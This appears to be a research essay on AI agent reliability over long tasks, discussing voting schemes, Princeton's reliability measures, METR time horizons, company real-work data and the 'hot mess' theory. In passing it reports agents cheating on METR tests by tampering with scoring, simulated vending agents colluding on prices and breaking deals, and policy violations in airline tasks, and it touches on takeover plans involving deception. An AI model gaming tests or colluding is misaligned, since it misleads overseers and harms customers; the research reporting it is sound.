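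This result refutes the strong claim that a system built from error-prone language models must fail on a long enough task. LeCun's formula still describes a single chain of unchecked steps, but voting lowers the error rate at each step faster than the task grows. The result did not depend on self-correction, since no call to the model reviewed an earlier one.

### Why the steps must be small and checkable

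Voting works only if copies of the model rarely make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, some steps were much harder than average, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When they kept long or badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if the errors were independent.

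Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where a majority vote among answers from Gemma 3 12B improved results only slightly. One likely reason is that every copy received the same history, including the same earlier errors. Each MAKER call included only the current position, so the model had no record of past mistakes to imitate.

Small steps also keep the cost down. If each call had to produce 100 moves, two copies would agree only when all 100 matched. With an error rate of 1% per move and a target of 95% success, Meyerson and colleagues' formula implies that the whole puzzle would cost about twice as much. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost more than 10,000 times as much, because hardly any answers would be entirely correct.

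The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, a few lines describe the whole position, and every step has one correct answer that software can compare exactly. A short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it to study long execution. They leave open how a system could find a good division into steps by itself. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this gap is large, since most of the errors they traced began as wrong decisions or invented facts. Copies working from the same mistaken plan could agree on every step of it.

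MAKER is still relevant to plans with steps that an agent can take only once, because the voting happens before the action. An agent could consult many copies of itself before sending a message it couldn't take back. This would remove many of the random slips that make such steps dangerous in the compounding formula, but it would do little about errors the copies share, such as a wrong belief about how people will respond.

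## How consistent agents are when the same task is repeated

Voting removes many errors because a model's mistakes vary between attempts. This variation is a problem for anyone who relies on a single attempt, since an agent that booked the right flight yesterday may book the wrong one today from the same request. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues measures how often this happens, along with several other kinds of unreliability.

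### Twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark is the airline part of τ-bench, in which agents change and cancel customers' bookings. Earlier research had found faults such as wrong answer keys in 24 of its 50 tasks, so they relied on the other 26.

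Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in each model's output, leaving only subtler causes of variation such as rounding differences on busy servers. They then varied the conditions by having GPT-4o reword each instruction five ways, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing field names and data formats. Agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

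| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail together |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
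| | Environment | The same ratio when formats and names change |
| | Prompt | The same ratio when the instruction is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
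| | Harm severity | One minus the average severity of the violations |

All the scores run from 0 to 1. The overall reliability score excludes safety and is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Reliability improved slowly over the study's 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The same contrast appears in *Key Findings* on the study's website, which is part of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). On GAIA, agents' accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%, but their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page.

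This contrast arises partly because most agents already score above 0.9 for robustness, so a third of the overall score has little room to rise. The most accurate agent on GAIA fails about three quarters fewer tasks than the least accurate, and its reliability score is about half as far from perfect (0.16 away rather than 0.31). Measured this way, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

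Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show where the gains came from. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model from 2024.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
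| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Predictability accounts for more than four fifths of the rise in overall reliability from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. Consistency rose by about 0.1, and robustness did not rise.

Compliance improved most between the older model and the two newer ones. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 6%. The average severity of violations fell only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.60, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in the study.

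The overall score also depends heavily on how its components are weighted. One agent on GAIA answers only 25.7% of questions correctly but has a reliability score of 0.82. GPT-5.5 answers 62.8% correctly but scores 0.79, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for the model. GPT-5.5 is more predictable but less consistent than the other agent, so a user who cared mainly about predictability would rank it higher. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are subjective and advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their work.

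### How often two attempts disagree

With five runs per task, an outcome consistency of 0.84 means that for two randomly chosen runs of the same task, one succeeds and the other fails about 10% of the time. GPT-5.5 scores 0.60 on GAIA, which corresponds to 25%. It answers about 63% of questions correctly on average, so it would answer a randomly chosen question correctly twice in a row only about 50% of the time.

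An agent that fails a task every time gets the same outcome consistency score as one that succeeds every time, so agents with very different success rates can have the same score. The most accurate and least accurate agents on GAIA both score 0.84, but the first would succeed twice in a row on about 74% of tasks and the second on about 8%.

This complicates the finding that larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their runs diverge more. That is plausible, but a small model could also score as consistent because it fails most of the tasks every time. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare large and small models on tasks that both sometimes solve. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also improved less than their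 accuracy.

Agents also vary in how they carry out the same task. They tend to choose similar types of action each time but take them in a different order. On GAIA, consistency scores range from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. Harder questions make the cost of a run less predictable, especially for the Gemini models and many Claude models, which take many more actions on them. Such variation is harmless if every route leads to the right answer, and it may be welcome in creative work. But it matters to auditors who have to check how an agent reached a decision, and to anyone trying to detect misbehaviour by comparing an agent's actions with its usual pattern.

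These figures may be too favourable, because users often run models with more randomness than the study allowed. The study also used only one agent framework for each benchmark. Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from that version are out of date.

### Technical faults and reworded instructions

On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools failed at random, and all of them kept at least 91% when names and formats changed. Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more. Nine agents lost more than 15% of their accuracy, and the worst lost about a third, even though a person would have understood that the task was the same.

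The two tests may not be equally hard, which could explain the pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call counterintuitive. When a tool times out or returns garbled data, the agent can see that something went wrong and can often try again. The faults in UndoBench, where a payment might or might not have gone through, were much harder to handle. A reworded instruction produces no error message, so an agent that misreads it has no reason to stop. Some rewordings could also have dropped a detail needed for the correct answer, in which case the test would count a faulty paraphrase as an agent failure.

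Newer models generally lose somewhat less accuracy when tasks are reworded, and GPT-5.5 lost none on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku also lost none, but its perfect robustness score means much less. The score is the ratio of accuracy after rewording to accuracy before, and an agent that fails four tasks in five has few successes to lose.

Sensitivity to wording is a serious defect in a product because customers phrase the same request in many ways. It is weaker evidence that an agent pursuing its own aim would be unreliable, since that agent would not depend on someone else's phrasing at every step. Sensitivity to wording would still matter if the agent had to pass instructions to copies of itself or to other agents.

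### Whether agents know when they will fail

An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Recent models are much better calibrated, but on τ-bench this may have little to do with better self-knowledge, because overconfident agents can become well calibrated just by succeeding more often. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score about 0.31 for calibration at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy, 0.70 at GPT-5.2's and 0.90 at GPT-5.5's, close to the models' actual scores of 0.33, 0.73 and 0.89. GAIA provides better evidence that self-knowledge has improved, because GPT-5.5 scores 0.88 there, and the same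 fixed confidence would earn it only 0.73.

Discrimination has improved on τ-bench, where Claude 3 Haiku was on average more confident in its failures than in its successes. It has not improved on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA has the lowest discrimination of all 15, at 0.57. Another agent has 68.5% accuracy, a discrimination of 0.80 and nearly perfect calibration, so an agent can be both highly accurate and good at assessing itself.

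This weakness matters for plans with steps that an agent can take only once. An agent that can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones will go ahead with both instead of holding back when it is likely to fail.

Rabanser and colleagues infer from the uneven progress that developers have deliberately worked on calibration and safety but not on consistency or discrimination. If so, two years of slow improvement are weak evidence of how quickly consistency would rise once developers aimed for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards every success equally, so it gives no extra reward for turning a task that an agent solves four times in five into one that it always solves, though developers could add one. The study cannot show whether consistency is hard to improve or developers just haven't tried very hard.

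### What changes as tasks get longer

GAIA and τ-bench contain mostly short tasks, but the competence premise is about long ones. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON to study how failures change as the same kind of task gets longer. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes extra actions.

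They lengthened operating system and database tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip, such as permission checks or filters. They lengthened website and simulated robot tasks by joining several tasks into one. They then collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, and had a language model sort the failures into seven overlapping categories.

As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures came to account for most failures. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it finished transferring the data. Memory failures include forgetting a constraint the user set at the start. The task length at which agents failed also depended strongly on the type of work. A simulated robot could reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely at a three-step task, while web agents handled tasks of that length without much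 trouble.

Success rates always fall when tasks are joined together, even if an agent forgets nothing, so the change in the types of failure is more informative than the fall in success. However, that change depends on the language model's labels, which two people checked by labelling 40 runs themselves. On kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the people scored 0.61 with each other and the model scored 0.84 against the human labels. That is a reasonable result, but the sample is very small. HORIZON concludes that larger models alone will not solve the problem, but testing two model families at one point in time is not enough to establish this.

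Khanal and colleagues also found large differences between types of work in their study of ten open-weight models. With partial credit for completed subtasks, average scores in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, they fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The number of actions an agent must get right therefore seems to matter more than the time a person would need.

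Models' results on short tasks did not reliably predict their results on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both succeeded at about 75% of the shortest tasks, but Llama's success rate on the longest tasks was 55% and Qwen's was 34%. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score on short tasks and came fourth on the longest.

Khanal and colleagues also report that strong models become more variable on long tasks while weak ones become less so, and they treat this as a sign of capability. But the pattern follows almost entirely from the success rates. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is 50%, so a model becomes more variable when its rate drops from 94% to 83% and less variable when it drops from 18% to 5%.

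In a further experiment, agents could write notes that the software added to every later prompt. This lowered the scores of six models on longer tasks and made little difference to the other four. The researchers stopped any attempt that used more than 120,000 tokens of input, and the notes counted towards that limit. The result suggests that simple note-taking can lower scores under a tight token limit, but it is weak evidence against memory systems in general. The limit may also have cut short some long tasks that the agents would otherwise have finished.

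### Losing the thread

People who watch agents work sometimes describe a more dramatic failure, in which the agent starts looping or contradicting itself. Khanal and colleagues tried to detect such meltdowns automatically and found the most in two of the best models they tested. DeepSeek V3 supposedly melted down in 19% of its attempts at the longest tasks, although it succeeded at about 80% of them. Their detector looks for a rise in the variety of tools an agent uses. At the threshold they chose, five successive calls must include at least four different tools, which could easily be ordinary work. An agent stuck repeating the same call would not trigger it. The detector therefore probably produced the finding that better models melt down more often.

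Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, shows more clearly how agents lose track of a task. The agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Each job is easy, but the agent has to keep doing them for months of simulated time. In the first results, published in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely returned. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

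These breakdowns had no clear link to when the context window filled up, which suggests that the agents were not simply running out of memory. An agent could record a false belief about a delivery early on, and that error could affect everything that followed, as uncorrected errors did in other long runs.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year, far more than any model had earned.

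Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) described a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing simulated vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a price floor to its rivals and then quickly undercut it. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended with the most money, $11,182.

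That is about 18% of the human estimate, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the estimate is not for three rivals sharing a busy street. A low balance is also ambiguous evidence about coherence, since an agent could stick to its business all year and still set poor prices, and an average over several runs could hide one that collapsed. The price-fixing is clearer evidence of coherence. An agent that proposes a price floor to its rivals and then undercuts them is responding to their behaviour in a way that serves its own sales, unlike an agent that reports a $2 fee to the FBI.

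## How fast the length of reliable work is growing, in tests and in real use

The Princeton researchers found that reliability on short tasks has improved slowly. METR's time horizon has grown much faster, and many forecasts of very capable AI depend on it. But METR measures it on test tasks, and records from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that agents can be trusted only with much shorter jobs in real work.

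### METR's series up to November 2026

Most tasks in METR's earlier suites took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. By spring the best models were solving so many of them that the suite could no longer measure their limits. METR therefore added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

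*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline measure is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so the working-week figure probably also refers to a 50% success rate. The table lists this estimate beside earlier ones that Lee collected.

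| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours |

From o1 to Astra, the horizon grew sixtyfold in 21 months, which is consistent with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing power. The November results show no sign of a slowdown yet.

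Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. The longer tasks should help, but the times humans need to complete them are partly estimated, since few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test. An error in those estimates would shift the time horizons of all the leading models together.

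### The 80% horizon

An agent with a 50% chance of completing each step of a ten-step plan would finish the plan about once in a thousand tries. With an 80% chance on each step, it would finish about once in nine tries. The 80% horizon is therefore a better measure of dependability than the 50% horizon.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, notes that METR first measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes. The two measures can also rank models differently. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, while o3 and Claude 4 Opus tied for the longest 80% horizon.

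GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. At that ratio, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an 80% horizon takes about nine months to reach today's 50% horizon. If the ratio is similar for Astra, its 80% horizon is a little over seven hours. But the ratio varies a good deal. Claude Opus 4.6 initially had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of nearly 14, because its success curve was unusually flat.

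Marcus argues that the suite could still measure plenty of improvement when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to have exhausted it, because the model was far from perfect at the 80% success threshold and would have been even further from perfect at 95%. He also credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verifiers rather than to larger language models. If he is right, the growth is better evidence of progress in the systems built around language models than in the models themselves.

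The 80% horizon has still grown quickly. When GPT-5's result came out, a commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. One of the scenario's curves required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and the commenter could not see how any model would reach that. In early 2026, Mythos Preview did, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. On this measure the forecast was too early by only a few months, although METR had changed its task suite in the meantime.

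### How cheating changes the score

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the work, for example by finding the stored answer or tampering with the scoring program. METR then has to decide how to count the attempt. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

A 25-fold difference could come from reclassifying two in five attempts on the longest tasks, so it need not mean that the agent cheated on almost every task. If the success curve has the same moderate slope in both cases (a β of 0.6), an 11-hour horizon implies 44% success on tasks that take a person 16 hours, and a 270-hour horizon implies 84%. The horizons differ by much more than the success rates because the curve is extended far beyond those tasks.

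Counting cheating as failure understates an agent's ability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. The lower figure, which counts cheating as failure, is the better guide for someone deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised, because a faked result is useless and may be harder to spot than an obvious failure. A trend in horizons also depends partly on how often models cheat and how many of those attempts METR catches.

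### Tasks that need judgement

The November update added some tasks that need judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

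Models have still improved at the design task. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But Faisal says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though a design could be competent by a scoring guide's standards and still not be worth the time to run.

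AI agents may be only a few doublings behind in evaluation design compared with programming, but a scale that runs from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't show whether progress is exponential. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This leaves a gap in the evidence about takeover, because much of a long plan against human opposition would consist of choices with no automatic test, such as whom to deceive and when to wait.

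### What OpenAI's and Google's records show

With *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish detailed records of how often agents succeed at its own staff's work. The company used an AI classifier to judge researchers' sessions with coding agents, grouped by how long a person would probably need for the task. The analysis excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine or was unsure about.

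Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with the need for intervention, because such a system can be useful even if people often have to correct it.

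An update in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers still valued the agents highly. In October, the median researcher had $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices. In a survey, the median answer was that keeping the agents for three months would be worth giving up 40% of the team's headcount.

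Google published a similar chart, covering only one period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon, its newest leading model. Naam used both companies' data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI.

The figure in OpenAI's own data was lower than 16 minutes. Naam raised it to allow for researchers' ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the agents used. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so some of the difference between the two companies may come from his method rather than their models.

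The two success rates OpenAI gives for October allow a rough check of Naam's estimate. Fitting METR's curve to them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since this fit has only two points and makes none of his adjustments, but the fit does show that his estimate is reasonable.

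Naam then compares these figures with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index, so an analyst can use a new model's score to estimate a horizon METR has not measured. These estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their respective real-work figures.

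The comparison is therefore between real work and an extrapolation, though the extrapolation seems sound as a forecast of METR's own results. Nine hours is close to the roughly seven that Astra's 50% horizon suggests. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, and METR's new suite then gave about a working week. Naam calls the charts wrong because they don't describe real work, but he accepts that they may be right about the benchmark.

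### Why agents do worse at real work

The nature of the gap between tidy and messy work is one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Several explanations for the gap are probably partly right, and they have different implications for the sceptical argument.

**Experts work faster than METR's testers.** Unlike METR's testers, an OpenAI researcher already knows the code, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert may be up to ten times faster. At that speed, a job that takes the researcher 16 minutes could count as 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold for OpenAI and from 41-fold to about fourfold for Google. This could be the largest single explanation for the gap, and it reflects a difference in units rather than any weakness in the agents.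 But ten is the top of the range, and the full adjustment applies only if OpenAI's estimates of human time refer to its own experts and not to a typical programmer.

**Some requests are unclear or impossible.** These fail however short the task is, which lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of requests are bound to fail in this way, then on a curve with METR's average slope, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of about 2.2 and the 50% horizon by less than a third. If 18% are bound to fail, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of 14. This may help explain why the gap seems wider at 80% than at 50%, where it is about 18-fold (40 hours against 2.2). Naam's adjustment should already have removed much of this effect from OpenAI's figure, and he says the uncertainty around it does not change his conclusions much.

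**Agents lack the background knowledge that staff have.** A benchmark usually supplies everything the agent needs, but at work the relevant facts may be in old files or known only to a colleague. GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, is meant to include the work of finding such facts. In one task, about a private equity deal for a snack company, the agent has to find what is relevant among about 2,000 files. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model passed 12% of tasks across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters blocked some of the work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so the scores do not measure ability alone.

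But unfamiliar code cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's staff report that agents are especially good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems, which no outside model has had access to. Several teams that used to hold office hours for such problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Agents seem to lack knowledge that nobody has written down, or that they do not know to look for.

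**People disagree about what counts as success.** In the same report on GDPx, experts who graded a set of professional tasks agreed only 71% of the time. If graders made mistakes independently, each would be wrong about 18% of the time, so flawless work would pass only about 82% of the time and the 80% horizon would mostly measure grading errors. OpenAI reduced this problem by leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes, but that probably excluded more of the work that needs judgement, so its figures may make the agents look better than they are.

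Witkin also points to two features of METR's method that could inflate its horizons. Few of its tasks require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and the people it timed were a small group mostly drawn from the researchers' circle. If those people were unusually slow, every horizon would be too long.

Most of these explanations would make the gap a roughly constant factor, since experts are not getting faster and there is no obvious reason for graders to disagree more each year. But reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may do little to supply missing background knowledge. If that is the main cause, the gap could widen as benchmark scores rise.

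### Whether the gap is fixed or widening

If the gap stayed fixed at 33-fold, it would amount to about five doublings. With steady doubling at METR's present pace, agents would take about 18 months to do in real work what today's benchmarks suggest they can already do. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

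OpenAI's published success rates give some support to this claim. Fitting METR's curve to the March figures in the same way as the October ones gives:

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both grew more slowly than METR's benchmark horizon, and the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents became much better at long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones, as one would expect from the Princeton measurements.

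The 80% figures are very sensitive to small errors, though, because they come from extending a curve from success rates below 50% up to 80%. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would be 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. METR acknowledged this quirk in its own 80% figures, which can fall when an agent gets better at hard tasks. Naam also had OpenAI's results for shorter tasks, so his estimate should be more reliable than this one, but it covers only four months.

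The data look different at a fixed task length. Between March and October, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months and the success curve had METR's average slope, the odds would rise 3.2-fold. So agents improved about as fast on real tasks that take a few hours as the benchmark trend predicts. This is the best evidence that the gap is a fixed factor, at least for longer work, and it does not depend on extending the curve to a success rate nobody observed.

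The tasks also changed during the year. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work, which would make agents seem to improve more slowly than they really do. Researchers also used agents more for monitoring training runs, which agents are unusually good at, and this would make them seem to improve faster. If half of an agent's tasks were monitoring and half were writing code for running models, OpenAI's rates would give 52% success overall. If one fifth were monitoring and the rest were writing code, the same agent would succeed at 36%.

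Growth could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, mainly concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (quoted in the newsletter thezvi). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data for the assessment, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

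Anthropic's staff told METR that the help came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone. Agents can therefore speed up the development of more reliable successors before they are reliable enough to work unsupervised, as long as people catch their mistakes. This weakens any argument that agents' unreliability will slow efforts to fix it. However, METR's estimate rests mainly on benchmark scores, so it does not show that reliability in messy work is improving any faster.

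The difference between a fixed and a widening gap matters a great deal over a few years. For agents to succeed 80% of the time at real tasks that take an expert a 40-hour week, Naam's 16 minutes would have to grow 150-fold, or a little over seven doublings:

| Doubling time of the 80% horizon in real work | Time to reach a 40-hour week |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's benchmark trend) | about 2 years |
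| 6 months | about 3.5 years |
| 19 months (the fit to OpenAI's two bands) | about 11 years |

OpenAI's data cannot yet rule out any of these rows. Sceptics have good evidence from the companies themselves that today's agents are unreliable in ordinary work, but seven months of records from one company are too few to show that agents will stay unreliable for a decade.

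## Whether failures are random or pursue a goal

To tell whether an agent's failures are random or are steps towards a wrong goal, researchers have to run the agent many times on the same task and compare its failures. The failure rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

### The hot mess theory

If Sohl-Dickstein is right that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, the failures of very capable systems should be mostly random. He argued in 2023 that when a language model behaves oddly, it is almost never following a clear goal of its own. The behaviour usually depends on chance or on small details of wording.

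His survey compared rankings of intelligence and coherence. He sensibly guarded against bias by keeping his hypothesis from the raters and shuffling the lists. The raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar rated intelligence.

But the question about coherence mixed several ideas, including how well a single fixed set of goals explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that these are different, since an agent can have complicated goals without undermining itself. The intelligence rankings were also odd. According to a reader of the 2023 post, only two of the five raters placed GPT-3 above an oak tree. Another reader suspected a selection effect in the list of organisations. If organisations become well known by being either clever or coherent,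 the two qualities will seem to trade off among famous ones even if they don't in general. The survey is a good reason to test the theory but very weak evidence for it.

Sohl-Dickstein claims that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development. Another reason to doubt this, besides Jakub's objections, is that someone who sees an agent make a mistake once cannot tell whether it would make the same mistake again. Developers can find out by repeating a test, but an agent at work usually does each job only once.

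### Splitting error into bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues replaced the survey's rankings with a measurement. They used a standard result from statistics, which splits a system's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually study how answers change when they train a model again, but Hägele's team kept each model fixed and repeated the question. They then calculated what they call error-incoherence:

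error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Both totals cover all the questions in a set. The result is 0 if a model makes the same error every time, and close to 1 if nearly all its error comes from variation between attempts.

Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model answers it 30 times. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. The squared distance from the correct answer is then 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. If the model chooses A 12 times and B 18 times, its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), and

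- error = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- bias² = 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72
- variance = 1.2 − 0.72 = 0.48
- error-incoherence = 0.48 / 1.2 = 40%

Other patterns of answers give very different results:

| Answers in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A 12 times, B 18 times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 12 times, B, C and D 6 times each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
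| A 29 times, B once | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 97% |

The second and third models are right equally often, but the third is more incoherent because its wrong answers are scattered. The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use a related formula based on cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The researchers report the same general patterns with both formulas.

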